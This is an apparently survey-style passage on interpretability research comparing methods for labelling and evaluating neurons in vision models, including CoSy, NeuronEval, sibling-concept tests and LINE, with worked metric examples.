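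The raters were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States, each with more than 10,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 98%. They earned 5 cents for every 15 photographs. In a test on ten units with known ImageNet labels, they were wrong about 23% of the time. Agreement in the main study was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.27 for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for ViT-B/16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three of the researchers reached a kappa of 0.77 on the ten test units, so the low agreement was partly due to careless or confused raters. Some descriptions were also impossible to rate, such as "Undetermined Selectivity", which MAIA sometimes returned.

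To handle these errors, the researchers combined the votes using Bayes' rule. With a 23% error rate and an assumption that 5% of photographs show the concept, three yes votes give a 66% probability that it is present, while two out of three give only 15%. A second version of the scores replaces the fixed 5% with SigLIP's estimate for each photograph, which can outweigh a unanimous vote. If SigLIP puts the probability at 0.1%, three yes votes still leave it below 4%.

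### Which methods the raters compared

To save money, *Beyond Top Activations* first used SigLIP alone to screen the methods, which it limited to one concept per description. This produced the following average correlations, where higher is better:

| Method | ResNet-50, layer 4 | ViT-B/16, layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, using SigLIP | 0.241 | 0.297 |
| Linear Explanations, using dataset labels | 0.179 | 0.270 |
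| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.134 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.105 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.150 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.034 |
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.019 |

The raters saw descriptions from five methods, which were CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, Describe-and-Dissect, MAIA and the SigLIP version of Linear Explanations. Linear Explanations is Oikarinen and Weng's method, which normally describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts. The raters did not see MILAN's descriptions because MILAN came last on both networks. FALCON was not in the comparison.

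The raters judged descriptions of 100 random units per network. The table shows the final version's average correlations, with the first version's overall averages in the last column:

| Method | ResNet-50, raters | ResNet-50, raters and SigLIP | ViT-B/16, raters | ViT-B/16, raters and SigLIP | Average | Average in first version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.126 | 0.180 | 0.102 | 0.245 | 0.163 | 0.195 |
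| CLIP-Dissect | 0.102 | 0.136 | 0.093 | 0.157 | 0.122 | 0.160 |
| INVERT | 0.098 | 0.147 | 0.064 | 0.117 | 0.106 | 0.122 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.101 | 0.118 | 0.069 | 0.090 | 0.095 | 0.120 |
| MAIA | 0.088 | 0.099 | 0.056 | 0.126 | 0.092 | 0.125 |

Linear Explanations came first and CLIP-Dissect second in both versions of the study. The other three methods are too close to rank, and MAIA went from third in the first version to last in the final one. The faster methods did at least as well as the slower ones. Describing all 2,048 units of the ResNet-50 layer takes CLIP-Dissect about five minutes on one graphics card, compared with about 55 hours for Describe-and-Dissect and 255 for MAIA.

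Linear Explanations' lead has a weakness similar to that of INVERT's lead in CoSy. Linear Explanations used SigLIP to choose its descriptions, and SigLIP also influences half of the scores. The lead over CLIP-Dissect is statistically significant on both networks when SigLIP helps to combine the votes (p = 0.002 and 0.004), but not when only the raters' votes count (p = 0.06 on ResNet-50 and 0.43 on ViT-B/16). The researchers got similar results with the newer SigLIP 2, but it is too closely related to SigLIP to be an independent check. As with CoSy, the team was also judging its own work, since members of the laboratory had developed Linear Explanations, CLIP-Dissect and Describe-and-Dissect.

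A further test in *Beyond Top Activations* did not use SigLIP for scoring. The researchers repeated Bai and colleagues' search for units that recognise new classes, this time with four labelling methods and three datasets. The average AUCs on ResNet-50 were:

| Dataset | Linear Explanations | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.787 | 0.763 | 0.751 | 0.697 |
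| CIFAR-100 | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.733 | 0.723 |
| Places365 | 0.727 | 0.726 | 0.679 | 0.692 |

Linear Explanations again came first, but on Places365 its lead over CLIP-Dissect was only 0.001. INVERT came last there, possibly because ImageNet's labels name objects and contain few words for scenes.

### Where the two rankings agree

The clearest comparison between CoSy and the human ratings is on the ImageNet ResNet-50, because both studies sampled units from its last block and averaged each channel over positions. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT scored almost the same in both studies, with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.96 in CoSy and correlations of 0.102 and 0.098 from the raters' votes alone.

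An AUC of 0.95 sounds excellent and a correlation of 0.10 sounds poor, but both can be true of the same description. The correlation between a unit's activation and the presence of a concept is

correlation = d × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the share of photographs that show the concept, and d is the difference in mean activation between photographs with and without it, in standard deviations. INVERT's MAD on this network was 4.62. If photographs of the labelled class raise the activation by about that much, and the class makes up 0.1% of the collection, the correlation is 4.62 × 0.0316 = 0.146. The measured value was 0.147 with SigLIP's help and 0.098 without it. The close match with the first figure is partly luck, since the studies used different samples of units, but it shows that the two results are compatible. The unit responds strongly to the class, yet the class accounts for only about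 2% of the variation in its activation, because almost all of the photographs show something else.

On ViT-B/16, INVERT was clearly ahead in CoSy, but CLIP-Dissect was ahead with the raters by about one and a half standard errors. The two studies used different kinds of unit in that network, so both measurements could be accurate.

MILAN ranks low in both studies, and crowdworkers rating top-activating images for Bai and colleagues also preferred CLIP-Dissect to MILAN. The SigLIP screening is the most useful evidence because it doesn't depend on whether SDXL can draw "white areas", although SigLIP may have trouble with such phrases too. MILAN's correlation of 0.092 on ResNet-50 is clearly above zero, but its AUC of 0.44 in CoSy is below chance.

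How much CoSy underrated MILAN depends on how broad MILAN's descriptions were. If they typically applied to 1% of photographs, a correlation of 0.092 would mean that activations were about 0.9 standard deviations higher on those photographs, which gives an AUC of about 0.74 if activations are roughly normally distributed. If they applied to 40%, the difference would be only 0.19 standard deviations and the AUC about 0.55. Phrases like "white areas" seem closer to the second case. In both cases, MILAN would score well below CLIP-Dissect (0.95) and INVERT (0.96) on this network.

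## Comparing a concept with its closest relatives

A description that names the wrong breed of dog can score almost as well in CoSy as the right one, because most of the control photographs show no dog at all. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, make the comparison harder by testing a concept against images of its co-hyponyms, or siblings, which are other concepts under the same broader term. For example, "golden retriever" and "pembroke", a breed of corgi, are siblings under "dog". A text-to-image model makes both sets of images, so a unit's response to the look of synthetic images mostly cancels out, as it does with MAIA's neutral images.

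### Proposing the concept

The method starts with the 50 images in a collection that activate the unit most. Because one unit may respond to several unrelated things, the method keeps only the 36 most similar images, chosen to minimize the largest distance between any two of their CLIP embeddings. It then shrinks these images, arranges them in a grid and prompts GPT-4V to describe what they have in common. Combining the images keeps the cost down and works with models that accept only one image.

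GPT-4V sometimes gave useless answers, for example that the image showed "a variety of objects in different settings". Hoang and colleagues added such answers to the prompt as examples of what to avoid. GPT-4V also tended to refuse when the images had no obvious common theme, which was another reason to keep only similar images.

Later work casts doubt on this way of choosing images. Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts*, had GPT-4.1 use each description to predict which new images would activate a feature. Their score runs from 0 to 100, with 50 as chance level:

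| Images used to write the description | Synthetic faces | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike among the top-activating images | 64.2 | 63.5 | 64.5 |
| Top-activating images, no similarity filter | 64.1 | 63.6 | 65.0 |
| Random images above the best activation threshold | 65.0 | 69.9 | 71.2 |

The similarity filter made almost no difference. The loss came from using only the most extreme images, which are less varied and can be outliers. For example, a feature for pale tissue staining may activate most on an empty slide. The comparison isn't exact, because Meissen and colleagues also showed GPT-4.1 some images with low activations, which the original method doesn't use.

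### Siblings, caption pairs and the score

The open language model LLaMA 2 13B finds a concept's siblings by producing a broader term for the concept, then listing five other concepts under that term. WordNet, a database of relations between words, could supply siblings for "golden retriever", but it has no entry for "red sedans". A language model can generate siblings for such phrases too, such as "blue sedans".

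For each sibling, LLaMA writes two pairs of captions. In each pair, one caption describes an image that contains the concept but not the sibling, and the other describes the reverse. Writing them together is meant to keep the concept out of the sibling's images. For example, one caption for the concept "nfl team merchandise" describes a collector's football helmet, and one for its sibling "tennis team merchandise" describes a tennis player whose outfit has a team logo.

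SDXL Turbo, a fast version of SDXL, makes five images from each caption. Five siblings, two caption pairs and five images per caption give 5 × 2 × 5 = 50 examples of the concept and 50 non-examples. The score is CoSy's AUC with siblings in place of random photographs:

s = (number of example and non-example pairs in which the example activates the unit more) / (50 × 50)

For one CLIP unit, "nfl team merchandise" scored 0.984, which means the example had the higher activation in 2,460 of the 2,500 pairs.

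### Huskies and dogs

Suppose one unit responds only to huskies, another responds equally to all dogs, and a labelling method describes both as "husky". When generated husky images are compared with ImageNet photographs, about 12% of which show dogs, the first unit gets an AUC of almost 1 and the second gets 0.94, so both descriptions pass. When they are compared with images of other breeds, the husky unit scores 1, but the dog unit drops to 0.5 because a beagle activates it as much as a husky does.

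The table adds the description "dog", whose siblings are other animals, and a third unit that responds most to huskies, less to other dogs and least to everything else. One in ten images generated from "dog" is assumed to show a husky.

| The unit responds to | Description | Score against mixed photographs | Score against siblings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies only | husky | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Huskies only | dog | 0.55 | 0.55 |
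| All dogs equally | husky | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| All dogs equally | dog | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Huskies most, other dogs less | husky | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Huskies most, other dogs less | dog | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Comparison with siblings shows that "husky" is too narrow for the unit that responds to all dogs. It doesn't show that "dog" is too broad for the third unit, because the dog images only have to activate that unit more than images of cats and horses do. Vague descriptions have easier siblings to compete with than precise ones, so a labelling method could raise its average score by being vague. Comparison with random photographs has the opposite bias and favours narrow descriptions. To choose between "husky" and "dog", an experimenter should therefore test both against the same images, including other breeds and other animals.

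Hoang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a simpler mistake, in which a golden retriever unit is described as "pembroke". If the non-examples are animals other than dogs, both "golden retriever" and "pembroke" are likely to score high. If the non-examples are other breeds, and the unit responds most to golden retrievers and equally to all other breeds, "pembroke" scores 0.5, or 0.4 if golden retrievers are one of the five siblings.

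Averaging over five siblings can still hide a mistake. If a unit responds equally to huskies and malamutes but not to other dogs, and malamutes are one of the siblings, "husky" scores (4 × 1 + 0.5) / 5 = 0.9, which looks good. Reporting a separate score for each sibling would show the problem without any extra images.

### Results on ResNet-50 and CLIP

Hoang and colleagues first applied their labelling method to 100 output units of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and found an interpretable concept for 99 of them, compared with 11 for FALCON. These figures mainly measure how often each method gives an answer. FALCON leaves out units that fail its thresholds, and its developers, Kalibhat and colleagues, estimate that single features explain less than 20% of the representations they studied. GPT-4V nearly always produces an answer, whether or not it is precise.

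Among the first ten units, the descriptions "goldfish" and "stingrays" match their classes. But the units for great white sharks, tiger sharks and hammerheads all got the description "sharks", and the unit for electric rays got "spotted creatures". The tench unit got "people holding fish", probably because many ImageNet photographs of tench show anglers with their catch.

On the units that FALCON described, the new method was usually better. For the scorpion and toucan classes, it gave "scorpions" and "toucans", while FALCON's top words were "swatch, carpet, iii" and "parrot, yellow, head". For the harvestman, a long-legged arachnid, FALCON's words included the exact name, while GPT-4V answered "spiders". Harvestmen are not spiders, and the score is meant to catch this kind of confusion between closely related concepts.

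The main text gives sibling scores only for CLIP, so it doesn't show whether the sibling score would have caught "spiders" or "sharks". "Sharks" would probably pass on the hammerhead unit, because the siblings of "sharks" would be other kinds of fish. Comparing the scores of "hammerhead" and "tiger shark" on that unit would be a more direct check.

The CLIP experiment covered 512 of the 2,048 channels in the last layer of a ResNet-50 image encoder, before the final pooling step. The researchers used a million images from LAION-400M, a collection of captioned web images, and started from each channel's top 100 images. MILAN described 168 of the 512 channels, about a third, simply as "text". The new method used that word about 50 times, and for many of MILAN's "text" channels it named a particular word or subject, such as video games. It also used many more distinct words.

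More specific descriptions are plausible for CLIP, which learned from web images and their captions. But variety is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that made up a new phrase for every unit would also have a large vocabulary. The sibling scores are better evidence, although they favour vague descriptions. All the scores of zero came from units for which GPT-4V refused to answer, so they don't measure how those units respond and should be left out of any average.

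### Choosing the wrong relatives

A description with two parts has more than one set of siblings. "Blue sedans" and "white sedans" test whether colour matters in "red sedans", but a unit that responds to anything red would also pass. Adding "red trucks" would reveal the problem. LLaMA's choice of broader term determines which part the score tests, and Hoang and colleagues report that the model tends to answer "cars" when they want "sedans of a particular color". Similarly, in the NFL example, tennis merchandise tests whether the sport matters, but a unit that responds to American football in general could also score 0.984.

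Some proposed siblings contain the concept. LLaMA gave "rectangles" as a sibling of "lines", but rectangles are made of lines, so a correct description could get a low score. The researchers added examples to the prompt to reduce such errors. Close siblings are also harder for the image generator to draw distinctly. If SDXL Turbo draws tiger sharks and great whites almost identically, even a correct description will score near 0.5.

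Comparing a concept with its siblings also can't detect when a feature responds to something that often appears with the concept but belongs to a different category. Bouanani and colleagues describe a feature that responds to spiderwebs, which several labelling methods called "spider" or "garden spider" because almost all its top images show a spider. The siblings of "spider" might be scorpions and ticks, which don't sit in webs. Generated images of spiders often include webs, so the wrong description would probably pass.

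Bouanani and colleagues corrected this label by pairing each top-activating image with the most similar photograph that activated the unit less than average. These photographs showed spiders and insects without webs, and the new label was "spider web". The method can also overcorrect. For an elephant unit, the similar photographs showed other animals, and the method removed so much of what animals have in common that it produced the label "elephant tree", which is a plant. The researchers used the similar photographs only to write descriptions, and scored those descriptions against 500 random photographs.

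Real look-alikes may not be reliable enough for scoring either. When Meissen and colleagues used them to help write descriptions, the results were worse than with random low-activation images on all three datasets. The researchers suggest that photographs differing only in the concept are rare. Generated pairs that differed only in the concept did better than random images on faces (67.2 against 65.9), where a hat or glasses can easily be removed. They did worse on tissue slides (60.5 against 68.4) and satellite images (65.2 against 69.6), where removing something like open water means replacing most of the picture.

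### A stricter version for brain regions

Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Specificity*, apply a similar test to regions of the human brain, using a model that predicts brain-scan responses to images. For each concept it tests, their system, BrainTRACE, proposes ten related concepts, which need not be siblings. Those for "person surfing" include "beach", "wave" and "a man fishing". BrainTRACE also edits the concept out of images while keeping the background, which would help with cases like the spider and its web. A vision-language model checks that the concept is absent from the comparison images.

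BrainTRACE compares the average response to the concept with the average response to the ten related images that produce the strongest responses, not all of them. To pass this demanding test with 100 related images and normally distributed responses of equal spread, the concept's average must be about 1.75 standard deviations above the average for all the related images, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.89. BrainTRACE runs a similar test with the edited images and averages the two results.

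Golbari and colleagues tested 260 concepts on one person's data. When they chose regions by response strength alone, 73.4% of the concepts failed on new images and 26.6% passed. When they used the stricter comparison, 23% failed and 38.7% passed. The system withheld the other 38% because they had already failed on the images used to choose the regions, which accounts for much of the drop in failures. The remaining failures often involved broad properties, such as sky and reflections, that still appeared in comparison images meant to exclude them.

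### A second, unrelated concept

Testing a unit on a concept's closest relatives, even a perfect set of them, doesn't reveal whether unrelated things also activate it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that single neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports a neuron that responds to both donuts and carrots, and Kalibhat and colleagues show a feature that responds to both mushrooms and water towers.

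Suppose 36 of that feature's top 50 images show mushrooms and 14 show water towers. Keeping only the 36 most similar images would probably remove every water tower before the images went to GPT-4V. The siblings of "mushrooms" might be moss, ferns and lichen, and the description would score close to 1. Random photographs wouldn't help much, since water towers make up only 0.1% of ImageNet's validation set. Running the labelling step again on the 14 discarded images would probably reveal the second concept.

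## NeuronEval: whether the scores detect descriptions that are too narrow or too broad

A description can be too narrow, like "mushrooms" for a unit that also responds to water towers, or too broad, like "sharks" for a unit that responds only to hammerheads. Oikarinen and colleagues developed NeuronEval, a common mathematical form for evaluations, and used it to check which scores fall when a description has either problem. CoSy's two scores fall reliably when a description is too broad, but often hardly change when it is too narrow.

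### Two lists of numbers

NeuronEval reduces an evaluation to two lists with one entry per input. The first contains the unit's activations, and the second records whether each input shows the described concept, as 1 or 0 or as a probability. A score is any function of the two lists. Evaluations differ in the function, the source of the second list, the inputs, and whether an entry covers a whole image or something smaller, such as a pixel. Oikarinen and colleagues fit evaluations from 19 studies into this form and compare 18 metrics.

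When people rate photographs, their answers supply the second list. When a model generates the inputs, the prompt supplies it. An image made from the description counts as 1, and every other image counts as 0, whatever it shows. The evaluations based on generated inputs fit in as follows:

| Evaluation | Inputs counted as showing the concept | Other inputs | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSy | Images generated from the description | Real photographs | Inverse AUC and MAD |
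| MAIA | Images from prompts that fit the description | Images from neutral prompts | Close to MAD |
| SASC | Sentences written to fit the explanation | Unrelated sentences | Close to MAD |
| SAND | Images generated from the description | Real photographs, used to set a threshold | Precision |

The paper calls CoSy's AUC "Inverse AUC". It measures how well a neuron's activation predicts whether the concept is present. The paper uses plain "AUC" for the reverse, which sorts inputs into active and inactive and measures how well the concept's presence predicts which are active. The two scores have opposite weaknesses.

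*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) labels units by using masks to show CLIP only the image regions that activate them. It also proposes generated images as a cheaper substitute for human raters in evaluating descriptions. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generates images from ten prompts, such as "[concept] in sunlight", and the score is the share of images that activate the unit as strongly as its top 1% of inputs. With a stricter threshold of 0.1%, the average share in the last block of ResNet-50 was 38% for SAND's descriptions, 23% for CLIP-Dissect's, 12% for Network Dissection's and 8% for MILAN's.

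Because of the threshold, a correct description of something common starts at a disadvantage to one that names only what produces the highest activations. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs, which appear in about 12% of ImageNet's photographs. At most one in 120 of those dog photographs can be in the unit's top 0.1%. Generated images of dogs may do better if they are unusually clear.

### Precision and recall for a unit that responds to pets

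Precision is the share of inputs showing the concept that also activate the unit. Recall is the share of inputs activating the unit that also show the concept. Some papers swap the two names because they treat the unit as a detector of the concept, rather than the concept as a predictor of the unit.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit is active on pets, so on the first three. Four possible descriptions of it get these scores:

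| Description | Recall | Precision | Intersection over union (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2/3 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| cat | 1/3 | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| pet | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 |
| animal | 3/3 | 3/6 | 3/6 |

Recall gives "pet" and "animal" the same score, and precision gives "pet", "dog" and "cat" the same score. Only "pet" gets the top IoU score, which is calculated here by counting images instead of pixels.

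Many common mistakes in neuron descriptions make them too narrow or too broad. If a unit responds to several unrelated things and the description names only one of them, the description is too narrow. The description "bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to flying birds.

### The Missing Labels and Extra Labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues apply the same idea to any metric by starting with a correct description and altering its labels. The Missing Labels test imitates a description that is too narrow by changing each label of 1 to 0 with probability one half. The Extra Labels test imitates a description that is too broad by changing each label of 0 to 1 with probability m/(n − m), where m of the n inputs show the concept. This doubles the number of positive labels on average.

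Both changes make the description worse, so a good metric should give it a lower score. The researchers rescale each metric to run from 0 to 1 and measure the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001. A metric passes if this share exceeds 90% on both tests, in theory and in experiment.

The theoretical version uses ideal units that output 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, for concepts found in 49.9%, 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% of inputs. The experimental version uses real units in eight settings, six with vision models and two with language models. Both versions use the datasets' own labels rather than generated images, so they test the formulas under better conditions than CoSy has.

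The table shows how often each metric fell:

| Metric | Missing labels, ideal units | Missing labels, real units | Extra labels, ideal units | Extra labels, real units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 100% | 98.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Precision | 0% | 45.7% | 100% | 99.8% |
| AUC | 100% | 95.0% | 60% | 59.2% |
| Inverse AUC (CoSy) | 60% | 52.8% | 100% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 60% | 59.8% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Correlation | 100% | 99.4% | 100% | 99.9% |
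| Cosine similarity | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 99.3% |
| AUPRC | 100% | 95.6% | 100% | 99.5% |
| IoU | 100% | 93.6% | 100% | 99.8% |
| F1 | 100% | 93.7% | 100% | 99.8% |

Only the last five scores pass. Cosine similarity is correlation without subtracting each list's mean. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 rises whenever IoU does, so the two rank descriptions in the same order.

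The figure of 60% for inverse AUC and MAD means that they passed at the three highest frequencies and failed at the two lowest. For inverse AUC, the reason is easy to calculate. Suppose an ideal unit's concept appears in a share γ of inputs. After half the labels are gone, a share γ/(2 − γ) of the supposed counterexamples still activate the unit fully. They tie with the remaining positive examples, and each tie costs half a point, so

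fall in inverse AUC = γ / (2(2 − γ))

Removing a random half of the positive labels lowers inverse AUC by 0.026 for a concept in 10% of inputs, and by 0.00025 for a single ImageNet class, which is in 0.1%. MAD behaves similarly, because the remaining positive examples have about the same average activation as the full set, and the others barely change the average of the much larger group they join. Doubling the number of positive labels lowers inverse AUC by 0.25 however rare the concept is, because half of the examples labelled positive then don't activate the unit.

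The percentages depend on the threshold of 0.001. On the output units of ViT-B/16, inverse AUC passed the Missing Labels test for 21% of units at that threshold, but for 78% when a fall of 0.0001 was enough. So the score usually moves in the right direction, but too little to be useful in CoSy, where fifty new images of the same concept can change a mid-range AUC by several hundredths.

Frequency also explains the exceptions. Two of the eight settings use bird photographs, where each concept, such as wing colour, appears in at least 5% of the images. In these two settings, inverse AUC fell for every unit on the Missing Labels test, and MAD fell for 95% of units in one and 96% in the other. CoSy's formulas can therefore detect missing labels for common concepts, provided that the labels are otherwise complete.

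### How much the tests establish

Nobody would use a random half of the dog photographs as a description, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the tests on ViT-B/16 with real broader and narrower concepts from WordNet. When they replaced the correct concept with its largest subclass, inverse AUC fell for 54% of units, compared with 52% for random removal, and MAD fell for 52%, compared with 58%. With real broader concepts, inverse AUC fell for 96% of units and MAD for 100%. The random tests approximate real mistakes well, at least for these two metrics.

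IoU and F1 pass the Missing Labels test only because the experimental result is an average over settings. For the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, each score fell, as it should, for only 57% of units. Both scores fell for almost all hidden units, but hidden units have no known correct description, so the researchers used whichever class or superclass had the highest IoU. This choice favours IoU, since a label selected for its high IoU is likely to lose IoU when it is altered. Correlation's pass is much more convincing, because it fell for at least 97% of units in every setting.

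Cosine similarity passes the test, but it changes greatly when 1 is added to every activation, even though this doesn't affect what a unit distinguishes. When Oikarinen and colleagues tried this on a network trained to recognise bird features, cosine similarity went from one of the best metrics at identifying the correct descriptions to nearly useless. They recommend correlation instead, because adding a constant doesn't change it.

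Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, so the researchers also compared metrics on units with known descriptions. They scored every pairing of a unit with a possible description and measured, again with AUPRC, how consistently the correct pairs came out on top. A value of 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0. For ViT-B/16, they did this first with the 1,000 ImageNet classes and then with 400 broader classes, and units for them, added:

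| Metric | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader classes added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.9998 | 0.940 |
| IoU and F1 | 0.999 | 0.876 |
| Inverse AUC | 0.942 | 0.812 |
| MAD | 0.9994 | 0.187 |
| Recall | 0.999 | 0.083 |

MAD was almost perfect when the choices were all separate classes. CoSy's own check was similarly easy, because it compared true class names with random ones. MAD did much worse once the choices included both "dog" and individual breeds, probably because a unit for all dogs responds to huskies about as strongly as to dogs in general. "Husky" then scores about as high as "dog" for that unit, and there are many such wrong pairs.

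CoSy might do somewhat better than 0.187, since it divides the difference by the standard deviation of the control activations and NeuronEval's MAD does not. Dividing would make scores more comparable between units, but it wouldn't help choose between "husky" and "dog" for the same unit, because both differences would be divided by the same number.

Correlation averaged 0.877 over all the settings for this comparison, inverse AUC 0.757 and MAD 0.695. Precision averaged 0.804, almost as high as IoU and F1 at 0.814, even though it fails the Missing Labels test outright. A metric that fails this test can therefore work well when few of the alternatives are narrower versions of the right answer.

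### "Dog", "pet" and "animal" in CoSy

CoSy's formulas give the following results for an ideal pet unit. The unit gives 1 on pets and 0 on everything else, and 4 of 100 control photographs show pets. The control mean is 0.04 and the control standard deviation is

s₀ = √[(4 × 0.96² + 96 × 0.04²) / 99] = 0.197

Every image generated from "dog" or "pet" shows a pet and gives an activation of 1, so both descriptions have a MAD of (1 − 0.04)/0.197 = 4.87. Each generated image gives a higher activation than 96 of the 100 photographs and the same activation as the other four. If half the images generated from "animal" show pets, their mean activation is 0.5 and the MAD is (0.5 − 0.04)/0.197 = 2.34.

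| Description | AUC, ties count as losses | AUC, ties count as half | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.96 | 0.98 | 4.87 |
| pet | 0.96 | 0.98 | 4.87 |
| animal | 0.48 | 0.73 | 2.34 |

The first column uses the formula printed in CoSy, which Zaigrajew et al. repeat in the LINE paper. With half credit for ties, "animal" scores exactly 0.25 less than "pet", the same drop as in the Extra Labels test. "Dog" and "pet" score the same under every version.

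A narrow description can score higher than a broad one when the unit responds more strongly to some of the things it detects than to others. Suppose a unit gives 1 on dogs and 0.8 on cats, and the four control photographs of pets show two of each. Images from "dog" average 1, while images from "pet", if half show cats, average 0.9. The MAD is 5.40 for "dog" and 4.84 for "pet", so the description that includes cats scores lower even though the unit responds strongly to them. INVERT's search, which maximises the same kind of AUC, showed this trade-off on a real unit: requiring the description to cover more photographs led to a lower AUC.

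### Why changing the metric is not enough

Replacing AUC with correlation or IoU, which both pass the tests, doesn't solve the problem, because CoSy produces the same two lists for "dog" and "pet" when it scores the ideal pet unit. With 50 generated images, the list of activations has fifty 1s from those images, then four 1s and ninety-six 0s from the photographs. The list of labels has fifty 1s followed by a hundred 0s. Any score computed from these lists must therefore be the same for both descriptions. IoU is 50/54 = 0.93, and correlation is 0.94.

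The images made from "dog" contain no cats, so they can't show that the unit responds to cats. The control photographs can, since they include two cats that activate the unit fully, but CoSy labels them 0 for both "dog" and "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues describe labels taken from prompts as inherently incomplete. Missing labels lower CoSy's AUC less than they would lower IoU. If 40 of the 100 control photographs showed pets, the correct description "pet" would still have an AUC of 0.80, with half credit for ties, but its IoU would drop to 50/90 = 0.56.

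Someone therefore has to find out what the real photographs show. Suppose that two of the four pets in the control set are dogs and two are cats, and that the set also contains four wild animals. Correct labels for all 100 photographs would separate the three descriptions:

| Description | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
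| animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

A vision-language model could supply these labels cheaply, and Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using one on all the inputs. They also suggest measuring precision on generated images and recall on real ones, then combining the two as F1. In this example, a person could see that "dog" covers just two of the four photographs that activate the unit by looking at only those four. CoSy was meant to replace this kind of rating, but rating activating images provides the evidence about recall that generated images lack. For a real unit, the rater would need a sample of all the photographs that count as active, since the top fifteen might all be dogs.

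Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the harmonic mean of the two kinds of AUC. It passes both tests on ideal units. In the comparison with the broader classes added, it scored 0.898, well above inverse AUC alone but below correlation. It needs the same labels on real photographs as correlation, so there is little reason to use it instead.

### The reply open to CoSy

Kopf and colleagues could answer that the Missing Labels test applies a standard to CoSy that they never adopted. They ask only that a description name "an input that strongly activates the neuron", and dogs strongly activate the pet unit, so "dog" should score high by their standard. If the unit responds somewhat more to dogs than to cats, "dog" should even score higher than "pet".

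This is a good defence of the formulas, and it also fits some uses, such as finding an example of something that activates a unit. It is a weaker defence of Kopf and colleagues' conclusions, because they present CoSy as a test of whether a description fits a neuron accurately. They also criticise studies based on top-activating images because such images may not represent a neuron's overall behaviour. The same objection applies to a description that covers only part of what activates the unit. A researcher who trusted the label "dog" and switched the unit off to stop a network responding to dogs would also damage its response to cats, and the CoSy score would not have revealed this risk.

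Kopf and colleagues call for complementary measures of quality, and the LINE paper adds a correlation check. Such a check matters most for methods that tend to write descriptions that are too narrow, because CoSy would hardly penalise them. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that Describe-and-Dissect and MAIA have this tendency. CoSy's bias is much less likely to explain MILAN's poor CoSy scores, since MILAN also scored badly on correlation.

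A low CoSy score means that the images generated from a description don't activate the unit. If those images show the described concept, the score counts against the description, whether it is meant to name something that excites the unit or to predict the unit's behaviour.

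## LINE: searching for the description that scores highest

CoSy scores finished descriptions, while LINE (LLM-based Iterative Neuron Explanations) uses a similar test to search for one. It generates images from a description, measures how strongly they activate the unit, and uses the result to propose a better description. Zaigrajew and colleagues posted the paper in April 2026 and later revised it. LINE has the highest CoSy scores of the methods they compared, but its search uses the same image generator as CoSy and almost the same score. Its lead is much smaller in a check without generated images.

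### How the search works

LINE keeps a scoreboard of ten concepts for each unit. To choose the first ten, it averages the unit's activation over the 50 validation photographs of each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The scoreboard starts with the five classes with the highest averages, plus five random ones to give the search some variety.

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, then proposes a new concept of one to three words. Its prompt contains the scoreboard, worked examples, and a list of its earlier proposals, which it must not repeat. In one of the worked examples, high scores for a soccer ball, a ladybug, dice and a dalmatian lead to "polka dots".

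SDXL makes five images of the new concept. The prompt is "A realistic photo of a [concept]" followed by a random camera angle and type of lighting. The concept's score is the unit's mean activation on the five images.

If the new concept scores higher than the lowest entry on the scoreboard, it replaces that entry. Otherwise LINE removes an existing entry at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score is below the highest, so the highest-scoring entry always stays.

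After ten rounds, LINE gives Llama the three best concepts and prompts it to name what they have in common. LINE scores this summary the same way and returns the concept with the highest score overall.

Llama receives only a list of names and scores for the unit, with no images, whereas MAIA's language model takes photographs as input and designs its own experiments.

### Mean activation as the score

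Zaigrajew and colleagues prefer the mean to AUC because several concepts often reach the maximum AUC, and Llama then can't use the scores to rank those concepts.

They object that MAD depends on the control photographs. Its size does, but the order in which it ranks concepts for one unit does not, because the control mean and standard deviation are the same for every concept. The concept with the highest mean therefore always has the highest MAD. LINE doesn't need a control set because it uses the mean, but it still searches for the description with the highest MAD, apart from differences in the prompt and the number of images. Its MAD in CoSy is therefore biased in its favour, for the same reason that INVERT's AUC is.

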